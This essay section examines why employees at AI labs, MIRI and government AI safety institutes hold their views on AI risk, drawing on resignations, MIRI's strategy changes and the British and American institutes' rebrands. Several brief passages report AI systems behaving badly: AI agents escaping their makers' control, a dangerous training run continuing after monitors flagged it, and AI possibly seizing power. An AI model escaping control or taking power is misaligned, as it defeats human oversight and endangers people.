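Someone who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic can judge them by the same standard, a comparison almost no survey offers. Coxon's description of OpenAI also matches leogao's guess that most of his OpenAI colleagues don't take extinction seriously. But Coxon had far longer to get to know OpenAI than Anthropic, and he mostly saw the teams that train models. If the difference between the companies is real, either hiring or what happens after hiring could have produced it.

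### How colleagues reacted

Soon after the announcement, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", and another wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public". The messages appeared in a New York Times report, reprinted by The Irish Times, that was based on interviews with a dozen employees of several labs. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that people had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time important staff who were still at the company endorsed the warning in public.

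Within the week, Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, also said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would "kill us all". Six interviewees said that workers were urging top executives to pause development.

The timing suggests that these people changed what they said more than what they believed. The Hugging Face attack had happened two months earlier, and employees at three labs had already met to discuss it. Coxon's announcement contained no new finding about AI that could have persuaded researchers at four companies in a few days. But it showed them that someone could say such things and many people would agree, which is how silence breaks in Kuran's theory.

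Employers may not have imposed that silence. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for regulation, said that people had kept quiet for fear of seeming "too alarmist, too extreme". A researcher can fear that reaction from friends, future employers or the public, even if her manager wouldn't mind. Leahy campaigns on this issue, which gives him a motive to think that most insiders secretly agree with him. The dozen employees weren't typical, since many people in those circles were meeting to raise awareness of the risks.

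The BBC spoke to several people who had worked at companies such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind and disagreed with the warnings. Some responded with "Lol" or "Haaaaaa", according to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*, an Albanian account of the BBC's report. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought the new fear was exaggerated because so little detail or evidence supported it. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

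Coxon contrasts the labs and thinks many people at OpenAI haven't taken in the danger. These answers suggest another reading, because some of those people would reply that they considered the argument and found it weak. From outside, that can look much the same as never having thought about it.

Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind before founding a safety research company, gave a different reason for the jokes. He said people had discussed the idea for years, and that staff at AI companies hadn't suddenly started thinking the previous week that AI would kill everyone. Coxon also thought the fear was old, so the two accounts hardly conflict on that point.

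Ball (2026) takes a harsher view in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, arguing that working in AI makes people less reliable commentators on it. If that is right, resigning probably doesn't restore their reliability, since they keep their training and their friends. The argument would apply to former employees who dismissed the risks as well as those who feared them.

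The most informative comparison may be between Coxon and his former colleague Evan Hubinger. Hubinger called Coxon "correct" and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. They seem to agree about the danger, yet one left and the other stayed. Stanciuc attributes this to their disagreement about whether fear of a less careful rival is a good enough reason to carry on.

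A resignation may therefore be weaker evidence of how large someone thinks the risk is than of whether she still accepts her employer's response to it. Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, made a similar point when she announced a group for worried AI staff two days after Coxon left. She said they might be asking whether to leave too, and encouraged those who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". Some staff who stay may be more frightened of the risk than those who leave.

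### Leavers who had already objected

The best record of dissent before a departure is probably Alex Turner's. He resigned as a safety researcher at Google DeepMind in July 2026 because he thought Google's agreement with the Pentagon lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Before leaving, he gathered more than 250 employees behind a petition and sent DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*. Google says it still opposes both uses, but Turner replies that its commitments aren't binding.

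Turner almost certainly held this view while he worked at Google, and his colleagues' signatures show that others shared it. But we can't tell whether he disagreed with Google from the start or only once it signed the deal. Almost all of the other signers apparently stayed. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, had resigned on "principle" in March over that company's own Pentagon deal, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). Both disputes were about what a company should do with AI, and people could take either side regardless of their views on extinction risk.

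Jan Leike's objection was closer to catastrophic risk. He and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities. He ended by urging OpenAI's staff to "act with the gravitas appropriate for what you're doing" (Fortune, 2024). Evidently he thought that many of them didn't, which is roughly what Coxon said two years later.

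Leike's case shows that OpenAI's hiring and culture had not produced agreement even among its safety leaders. He then joined Anthropic, which also builds frontier models. He seems to have been looking for a lab that shared his priorities, and his move would have made the two companies' views more different without changing anyone's mind. His own account is the only evidence of how long he had disagreed, and a rule against speaking publicly could have kept him quiet until he left.

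Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left in October 2024 and wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, as quoted in Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026). He added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find the statement controversial, which suggests he wasn't revealing a view he had been forced to hide. According to the newsletter Memorandum, the limits he complained of were on publishing research, which is evidence of publication review, not of a ban on opinions. He also wrote that it is hard to be impartial about an organization while working there, so he evidently thought employment could bias people's views as well.

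Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the chance that AI might wipe out humanity, according to *Can Humanity Survive AI*. We would need to know what he had been telling colleagues at Google before counting this as a clear case of an employer restricting speech. He had also recently changed his mind about how soon AI might surpass people, possibly because of new evidence.

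Hinton's statements since leaving Google are more helpful. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction seemed reasonable, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. That is the bottom of the 10% to 20% range he had given before. If working at Google had held down his private estimate, we would expect it to have risen in the three years since he left, but it doesn't seem to have.

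### Leavers whose views changed

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, wrote to his colleagues in February 2026 that the world was "in peril" from a series of connected crises, including AI. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, "within myself, within the organisation", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*. He planned to study poetry, so he was not writing to promote a start-up.

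Sharma's words "within myself" could describe motivated reasoning, pressure from colleagues, or tiredness and a wish to do something else. His letter gave no estimate of the risk and named no decision that he opposed, so it does not strongly support any of the explanations. Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI in the same week, was much more specific, but she objected to its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which have little to do with catastrophic risk.

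David Robinson seems to have changed his position quickly. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its framework for handling dangerous capabilities and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. In October 2026 he resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should work more like nuclear plants, with layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He called his former colleagues smart and well-meaning, but wrote that OpenAI was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security and working more with outside testers.

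On 10 September, less than a month earlier, Robinson was still recruiting an editor for OpenAI's work on safety transparency, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*. He may have been keeping doubts to himself, but the recruiting doesn't prove it, since someone who thinks a company is careless has good reason to hire more safety staff. He may also have learned something alarming. His essay describes a training run that continued for two and a half hours after monitors flagged it as dangerous, until someone stopped it by hand. His change of position is therefore consistent with both new evidence and a rule restricting what employees could say.

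The clearest account of a view that changed after leaving comes from Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led a team that built research tools. He resigned in about August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the company's existence made the world better off. He then had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that he had doubts while he was still there but "didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left".

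In Zarkesh's account of the bias, distrust of rivals is part of Anthropic's case for building frontier models, so anyone who comes to think better of those rivals has a weaker excuse for the work. People who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to suspect that they are doing harm, so continuing to distrust OpenAI is easier. He adds that biases are particularly hard to notice among intelligent, well-intentioned colleagues who share them.

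In this account, a person's opinion of himself is at stake. Zarkesh had worked at Anthropic long enough for some of his shares to vest, so he presumably still owned them when the company went public in November, the month of his letter. If so, his view changed but his financial interest did not, which is some evidence that money isn't the main cause.

The letter isn't enough to distinguish motivated reasoning from socialization, because its writer left his job and lost daily contact with colleagues at the same time. He may also have learned things from his hundreds of conversations, and he now has a reason to conclude that leaving was right. But he does credit Anthropic with several decisions that required sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run and moving researchers from capabilities to safety. Someone interested only in justifying himself might have left these out.

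### Leavers who thought their employer too fearful

Zarkesh partly runs against the usual pattern because he thinks Anthropic is too suspicious of its competitors, though not too afraid of AI. He thinks its low opinion of OpenAI and hawkish attitude to China have made it harder for companies and countries to agree on a slower pace. Coxon, who also left Anthropic, did not think it was too afraid of AI either, but he spoke of "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which he thought could help people justify pushing ahead.

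Public resignations by people who thought a frontier lab worried too much about AI itself are much harder to find. The nearest case is the former OpenAI employee who told the BBC that Coxon's fear was exaggerated, but nothing suggests this person left over that view.

The shortage of departing staff who publicly call their lab too cautious doesn't show that few employees hold that view. An engineer who thinks the danger is overblown can keep working at a cautious lab, while one who thinks her work may kill people will find it harder to stay. If the first engineer does leave, she may just take a better job, and a public complaint about her old lab's caution is unlikely to reach a huge audience. Suppose 50 employees think a lab is too worried and 50 think it isn't worried enough, and that 2% of the first group and 20% of the second eventually resign in public. The public would then see one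 resignation from the first group and ten from the second, even though the staff were evenly divided.

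## MIRI and the organizations around it

Jessica Taylor finished a master's degree at Stanford with job offers from Google and MIRI. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor (2021) recalls that she joined MIRI in 2015, knowing it would pay less, because she thought AI alignment mattered more than anything she was likely to work on at Google. MIRI is a nonprofit and has no shares to give its staff, yet they gave the highest estimates of risk in the 2021 survey. The simplest account of financial bias, that people believe whatever benefits their equity, can't explain those estimates.

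Donors are a more plausible source of bias. Dependence on them may help explain why MIRI exists, but it doesn't explain the staff's estimates well either. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) lists $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, out of about $6.4 million received by that December. In the survey a few months later, Open Philanthropy's four respondents averaged 35% and MIRI's five averaged 80%. If MIRI's staff had been adjusting their beliefs to suit their main funder, their average should have been closer to 35%.

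### From mathematics to campaigning

MIRI has changed its strategy several times, so one can ask whether its staff changed their views before or after each change. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", the mathematical study of how a reasoning system should make decisions about a world that it is part of. In 2017 it added a programme that, by its own later account, involved much more engineering. MIRI wanted to find a new basis for AI that people could understand from the start, instead of relying on gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections by which today's models learn.

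MIRI (2017) linked the new work to recent changes in its "overall picture of the strategic landscape". Taylor recalls that around the time of a conference at Asilomar in early 2017, a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AI was 5 to 15 years away, and that MIRI's leaders also came to expect it sooner. This may be part of the background. The leaders may have responded to good evidence or to a fashion among their peers. But staff research helped to lead the change, because one strand of the new work came from Benya Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher who had begun its predecessor about three years before MIRI described the programme in 2018.

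In its *2018 Update*, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private unless someone decided to release them. Nate Soares, the executive director, feared that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He wrote that researchers had been avoiding ideas they might later have to suppress, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats. He was optimistic about the new programme, writing that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

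In December 2020 Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He couldn't say whether the cause was their own mistakes, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Only the difficulty of the subject would be much of a reason to think AI more dangerous than before. But MIRI's leaders remained as pessimistic as ever about other people's approaches.

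Some staff left because MIRI was moving away from the work that suited them, while others tried to rescue the programme or started something else. The departures may have left the remaining staff more pessimistic on average, but the post does not give the number who left or show whether they were more hopeful than those who stayed.

In his "Death with Dignity" post of 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and should instead try to die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity by the log-odds of survival, so doubling the odds adds one "bit". Raising the chance of survival from 1% to about 2% counts for as much as raising it from 50% to 67%.

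A researcher who accepts this scale, on which work is equally worthwhile at any chance of survival, no longer needs hope to justify continuing. That removes one motive for optimism. It also makes pessimism easier to live with, because she can decide the cause is nearly lost and still see a point in her work. Yudkowsky meant the idea partly as a guard against self-deception, and it may well work as one, but it could also help sustain a group's pessimism.

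Many readers were unsure how much of the post was a joke. Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that the title was a joke but the pessimism was sincere. He said that MIRI did not tell researchers what probability to believe, and that they could choose their own direction without approval from Yudkowsky or Soares. He also said that a plurality of the research leadership, weighted by influence over decisions, put humanity's chances very low and would run MIRI accordingly. By this account, MIRI's institutional view was that of a few senior people.

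According to Bensinger, Soares's own estimate had moved in both directions. In 2014 a newspaper reported that he gave a 5% chance of building adequate safeguards into advanced AI. He became more hopeful after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the spirit of cooperation impressed him. He later became less hopeful because the political situation had worsened and he had decided that some key people understood the problem less well than he had thought. These changes look like responses to evidence, though Bensinger relied partly on what Soares told him years later.

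MIRI continued technical work for a time after Yudkowsky's post. Thomas Kwa joined a small research team there five months later, and the team later took on two more people, according to *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*. Yudkowsky began a new round of media appearances in early 2023, as a MIRI newsletter recounts. About a year later, MIRI (2024) made the change official, saying that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI said it made the change because it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier development.

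A commenter on MIRI's strategy update asked whether staff hired for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment could switch to campaigning for a halt. MIRI hired new people that year and introduced them in four newsletters. People who join an organization after it starts such a campaign presumably agree with it, so in this case the staff changed to fit the strategy.

Yudkowsky and Soares took the case to a wide audience in 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A reader of MIRI's fundraising appeal that year asked for help judging its future projects and was told they would be unlike anything MIRI had tried before, except perhaps the book. By 2026 MIRI was campaigning for a halt. Its plan for dealing with the danger had changed much more than its central warning.

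In both 2020 and 2024, the leaders seem to have lost hope first, and staff changes followed. This is weak evidence that leaders set the views. If leaders and other staff were equally likely to change their minds first, there would be a one in four chance of the leaders doing so both times. The leaders also wrote or approved most of the posts, so a junior researcher who lost hope in 2019 may have left no public record of it.

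### Jessica Taylor's account

Taylor left MIRI in 2017 and published her essay in October 2021, saying that fear had kept her from writing much about it before. In her account, MIRI became very secretive after its leaders began to expect human-level AI sooner. She and other researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on, because the answer might reveal that someone had a secret project. Instead they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

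She thought human-level AI was further off than the leaders did, and says people tried hard to convince her otherwise. They also told her she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract. Someone in the wider community said her view implied she thought herself better than Yudkowsky at "meta-rationality", roughly the skill of judging whose reasoning to trust. When she wanted to publish a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, people discouraged her, saying open discussion might bring it sooner.

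The attempts to persuade her are evidence of socialization. They had limited success, since she still disagreed about timing, though she says it took her many months to reject the group's way of seeing things. The pressure not to publish worked as an informal rule about what people could say, and it would have hidden her disagreement from outsiders even if people at MIRI sincerely believed that the post was dangerous.

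Much of her social life was in the same community. One of her most important friendships, with a housemate, grew out of a shared interest in psychological self-improvement, and she became more distant from old friends and family. If she had fallen out with colleagues, she could therefore have lost friends and perhaps her home.

Taylor had a psychotic break in October 2017, at a time when she was also using psychedelic drugs. She suggests it was hardly surprising that someone would come to believe her thoughts could destroy everything after a year among people who seriously discussed whether blog posts could destroy the world.

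Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who knew many of the people involved, disputed Taylor's explanation. He attributed this and other breakdowns in the community to a circle around Michael Vassar, MIRI's president from 2009 to 2012 and later a critic of it. Alexander admitted that he did not have hard evidence for all of his points. Vassar denied this account, and after they talked Alexander added that Vassar might not have been a central member of the group affected. Taylor answered Alexander at length in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021).

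This dispute has little bearing on whether MIRI influenced its researchers' views of AI. Even if Alexander is right about what caused her illness, colleagues may still have pressed her about timelines as she describes.

Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but that he felt misunderstood on several points. For example, she had described him as saying that "we" must carry out a particular plan to save the world. He said that he had meant humanity, not MIRI, and had offered the plan as an illustration without much confidence in it. He recalled regular miscommunication of this kind between them, and later called many of her claims "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". Another person, who had spent six years at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and then at MIRI, said that Taylor's experience was very unlike their own, but that this did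 not make it false.

Readers' reactions are hard to interpret. Taylor's essay had a score above 200 on the forum LessWrong before Alexander commented. By December its score had fallen to 61, while his comment had 382. Taylor thought he had discredited her in readers' eyes. Readers who voted the essay down may have been punishing a critic, or they may have thought she had left out something important. The early score still shows that many people in a community built around Yudkowsky's writing were willing to applaud criticism of MIRI.

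### MIRI, CFAR and Leverage Research

Taylor wrote about MIRI and CFAR and compared them with Leverage Research. The evidence about each organization is different, though people sometimes treat the three as one group.

CFAR ran workshops that taught techniques for clearer thinking. It was legally separate from MIRI but close to it, and in 2018 its president, Anna Salamon, sat on MIRI's board. CFAR ran some programmes specifically to bring promising people to MIRI, and looked for possible recruits at its ordinary workshops. Its staff later helped start workshops with a similar purpose for computer scientists. These let MIRI meet possible recruits, and let the recruits learn its way of thinking, before anyone applied for a job.

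"Debugging", in which one person helps another find faults in their thinking or motivation, is mainly a CFAR practice. Taylor says that Salamon did a lot of it, and that people with more standing could point out others' defensiveness without accepting the same criticism in return. This could make disagreement with a senior person look like a psychological problem. But Taylor doesn't say that anyone at MIRI had to take part.

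The overlap makes some incidents hard to assign to either organization. Taylor recalls Salamon objecting that Vassar was causing someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head". Taylor took her to mean that the community needed to agree on its leaders. Salamon said years later that she had been worried about bias, because Vassar's influence was producing only downvotes. The remark would be strong evidence of pressure to conform if Taylor understood it correctly, but on Salamon's account it was an ordinary complaint about one-sided criticism.

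Leverage Research, led by Geoff Anders, had its own plan for saving the world. Taylor's essay responds to Zoe Curzi, a former Leverage member, who described trainers there doing deep psychological work with people they lived with or made funding decisions about. Curzi also described an unofficial agreement among people who left not to speak badly of Leverage. Taylor reports some similar dynamics around MIRI and CFAR, but says nobody pressed her to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

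### How a small group could come to agree

MIRI had about 30 staff at the start of 2020, and many of them had read Yudkowsky long before they met him. His *Sequences*, a series of essays on reasoning from the late 2000s, helped create the community MIRI recruited from. In an example of self-selection, Taylor says the essays contained many ideas she had already reached on her own, and that the people around MIRI appealed to her because they took such ideas seriously.

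Self-selection is harder to separate from the other explanations when a researcher learned about AI risk from Yudkowsky's essays. She may already put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 80% when she joins MIRI, but have gotten that estimate entirely from Yudkowsky, its founder, whether he persuaded her with good arguments or just good writing.

MIRI also chose people who thought alike. In 2018 Soares wrote that it had once required an "extremely close fit" in research taste and could now relax this somewhat, but still wanted a fairly close one. This is reasonable for a small team working on an unusual problem. Taylor is harsher, saying she would probably not have been hired if she had been the sort of person to trust her own judgement over an organization's. She wrote that after a painful departure, and her continued disagreement about timelines is some evidence against her claim.

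Private research then cut off much of the criticism that might have corrected a shared mistake. MIRI listed this among the drawbacks when it adopted the policy, along with having more trouble attracting staff and donors. Since outsiders could not examine the programme, they also couldn't help work out whether it failed because alignment was too difficult or because its researchers made a mistake. The rule Taylor describes against asking about colleagues' projects would have made executives the main channel through which ideas spread, but it might also have kept researchers from copying one another.

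A group that lives together can still change its beliefs. During the pandemic, many of MIRI's researchers moved into shared houses in the countryside and worked in small groups. MIRI reported that research sped up and that its people changed direction more readily, and that the biggest change was giving up the programme begun in 2017. Close contact seems to have helped them abandon a shared plan, though it may also have led them to abandon it as a group.

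### Disagreement in and around MIRI

In late 2021 MIRI published long written debates between its own researchers and outsiders, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. In a discussion published that November, Yudkowsky said that Christiano's ideas were all wrong, but that Christiano was one of the few people trying to have foundational ideas at all. MIRI probably wasn't trying to shield its members from criticism, since it published its critics at such length.

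Yudkowsky and Christiano even found a disagreement they could test. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano gave about 8%. AI systems did so in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky's forecast by about 2 to 1. But the forecasts were about how fast AI would improve, and the two men disagreed at least as much about whether people could make it safe.

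In June 2022 Christiano published a list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. He agreed that AI systems might well take power from humanity deliberately and irreversibly, and that people might not agree about the danger until very late. Unlike Yudkowsky, he thought experiments on weaker systems would teach researchers useful things, and he considered Yudkowsky much too confident in his pessimism. Few people outside MIRI had studied its arguments as carefully, so his disagreement counts against the idea that those arguments would convince any careful reader. He is only one reader, though, and he had his own research programme to defend.

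MIRI's staff also disagreed among themselves. Soares wrote in 2018 of "significant uncertainty and disagreement about timelines inside MIRI", a year after Taylor had felt pressure on the same subject. Both accounts can be true, since people may tolerate disagreement in general and still press one colleague hard. The five survey answers all look high as percentages, but as odds they range from about 2 to 1 to 49 to 1. Those respondents agreed that the danger was very large, but not on whether there was a realistic chance of escaping it.

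Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, was at MIRI in 2020. He thought his biggest project that year was probably an overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. He called these the leading "prosaic" proposals, meaning that they rely on roughly the present kind of machine learning. He was therefore already interested in the sort of research that labs do before he joined one. MIRI's leaders were pessimistic about most alignment proposals they had seen, but MIRI employed him and publicized the work. His case suggests that MIRI tolerated real differences in approach, and that people with different approaches may later sort themselves into different organizations.

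### What MIRI's record supports

Self-selection is the best-supported explanation. MIRI recruited from its founder's readers, looked for people with similar research taste, lost some staff when it dropped a programme, and hired others when it turned to policy. Persuasion by published arguments probably explains a lot too, but much of it happened before people were hired. Taylor's account is some evidence that staff were pressured after joining, especially about timelines, and Soares's reply does not rebut all of it. The pressure not to publish on timelines may have hidden some disagreement, but it is a poor explanation for the high estimates of risk, since Bensinger's survey was anonymous.

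Motivated reasoning doesn't require a financial motive. Taylor describes a belief around MIRI that the future depended on a few unusual people, an idea that members of such a group have an obvious reason to like. But this motive should incline them to believe in a danger they can defeat. It fits Soares's optimism in 2018 much better than his admission two years later that the project had largely failed, or Yudkowsky's announcement that survival was out of reach.

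None of this can be measured precisely with so few people. In a staff of 30, replacing three people who put the risk at 40% with three who put it at 90% raises the average by five percentage points. Only five people at MIRI gave identifiable answers in 2021, and Taylor had left four years earlier. Even if every employee gave an estimate, most of them would have learned the subject from the same writer, so their estimates would be far from independent.

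## Government AI safety institutes

Government institutes that test AI models can't hire people who agree with their strategy and let them campaign for it, as MIRI could, because their officials have to serve whichever party wins the next election. These officials may believe anything they like about AI, as long as they help carry out the policy of the politicians in office and don't attack it in public. If everyone at such an institute describes the danger as the government does, they may just be doing their jobs, so outsiders can learn very little about what they believe.

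### What officials may say

In Britain this rule has a basis in the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, which requires civil servants to serve the government "whatever its political complexion" and to do so with integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. *The Civil Service code* (2015) defines integrity as putting public duty above personal interests, honesty as being truthful and open, objectivity as basing advice on rigorous analysis of the evidence, and impartiality as judging each case on its merits and serving governments of different parties equally well.

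Several of the code's rules limit speech. Officials need a minister's permission for any contact with the media, and they may not disclose official information without authority, even after they leave. Once ministers have decided on a policy, officials may not obstruct it by declining to act. An official who thinks an instruction breaks the code can complain to her managers and then to the Civil Service Commission. If that fails and she still feels unable to carry out the instruction, she has to resign.

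Other rules protect findings. Officials must correct their errors, and they may not mislead ministers or Parliament, or ignore "inconvenient facts" when giving advice. Suppose Ruth, the hypothetical lab researcher, had joined the British institute instead, and her tests showed that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen. She would need permission to tell a journalist that the government should ban the model. But she would have to include the result in her advice to ministers even if they found it awkward, and a manager who rewrote it to make the model sound safer would be breaking the code.

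Leaving a finding unpublished is harder to classify. The code tells officials to handle information as openly as the law allows, but doesn't let them release it on their own authority. Ministers could therefore withhold an accurate report without anyone altering it.

In the United States, the Hatch Act of 1939 bars federal employees from campaigning for a party or candidate while on duty and from using their office to influence an election. The Act doesn't stop them from voicing nonpartisan opinions about AI policy. But the Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the First Amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, so their managers have a lot of control over it.

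Each research agency writes its own scientific-integrity policy, which forbids officials to suppress or distort findings for political reasons. In May 2025 an executive order required agencies to reverse the Biden administration's changes to these policies. It also required them to put a political appointee in charge of handling alleged violations, so a scientist who thinks one appointee has suppressed her findings may now have to complain to another.

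### The British institute drops bias

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a team to study criminal misuse, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. The government also said the institute would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

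Ministers and the institute's leaders played down the change. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that it had focused on security from the start, according to Fortune (2025). Kyle said the work "won't change", but Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

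Hogarth was only partly right. The institute's founding document listed four areas for testing: dangerous uses such as weapons, effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of human control. Biased outputs came under effects on society, so the government removed only part of one area, but that part had been in the plan from the beginning.

The institute's remit still included catastrophic risk after its change of name. In a written statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the institute would be critical to addressing both. Its later work was consistent with this. In April 2025 its researchers published RepliBench, which tests whether AI agents can copy themselves onto other computers, and in July it launched a fund of about £15 million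 for alignment research. No senior member of staff seems to have resigned in protest at the new name.

The British case is therefore a weak test of whether officials change their minds to suit a new policy. Staff who had joined because they feared a catastrophe had little to object to, since the government had kept the work they cared about. A better test would be to ask those who had joined to study discrimination whether they now think it matters less or have just stopped talking about it.

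### The American institute loses its leaders

The redirection in the United States was larger and took longer. In February 2025, a month after President Trump took office, the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said she would step down. None of its staff were to attend that month's AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance spoke, according to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*. The administration was also reportedly planning to fire as many as 500 of the roughly 3,400 people at NIST, the institute's parent agency, or about 15% of the staff (Fortune, 2025). These reports don't show how many people left, but the planned cuts gave anyone with a good offer from a lab a reason to take it.

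In early March NIST sent a new research agreement to the outside scientists who worked with the institute. In it, NIST told them to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, according to Biometric Update. In the earlier version, NIST had encouraged them to find and fix discriminatory behaviour in models.

This went beyond civil service neutrality, because the scientists were not officials and the instruction covered their research aims as well as their public statements. The scientists were not told to falsify anything, but a scientist who stops testing models for unfair treatment can report all her results truthfully and her readers will still hear less about it. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, noted that NIST had long guarded its reputation as an apolitical champion of scientific integrity.

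Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI that June and, MeriTalk reported, promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". But a taskforce the institute had set up to test AI models for national security risks, with experts from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security among others, was still expanding in May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

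The centre then had three heads in four months. Collin Burns became director in April 2026 and lasted less than a week. The White House had him removed after realizing that he used to work at Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, an energy official in Trump's first term, left in July, and the administration gave no reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. That month the White House also left the centre out of Gold Eagle, its new programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

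By August, Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. By November it had taken its present name, CAISSI. It still had no permanent head that month, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

Meanwhile, control was moving towards the White House. In October, after a series of incidents in which AI agents had escaped their makers' control, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* reports that the force has 120 days to recommend a federal response. The administration was also planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*,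 which cites The Information. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked people at the centre to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that the White House will have the centre's findings altered or muted to suit the AI industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered them. The centre has gone quiet, but this might be because someone ordered it to, because nobody with authority was there to approve its reports, or because too few people were left to write them. Some people expect that moving closer to the president will instead bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

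Government institutes, like the labs, could mislead the public by publishing selectively. Before the centre stopped publishing, it had released assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. If it withheld the faults it found in American models, those models would look safer by comparison.

### Words chosen by politicians

One way to measure a change in an agency's direction is to compare the words it uses before and after. No one seems to have done a systematic count for either institute, but a small count is possible using the institutes' names and the stated aim of a consortium of companies and researchers that NIST set up in 2024 to support the American institute. The National (2026) quotes the consortium's old and new aims.

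| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the British institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute |
| Name of the American institute | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (later CAISSI) |
| Aim of the American consortium | "safe and trustworthy AI" | "AI innovation and adoption" |

"Safe" or "safety" appears in all three of the earlier phrases and none of the later ones. Both of the later American phrases include "innovation", which was absent from the earlier ones. This confirms that the two governments wanted to be seen to care about different things, but the count provides little evidence about staff because politicians approve names and slogans.

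The "Super Intelligence" order of September 2026 shows how misleading a larger count could be. The new term covers the same technologies as "artificial intelligence". According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order has no enforcement provision but declares that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old term.

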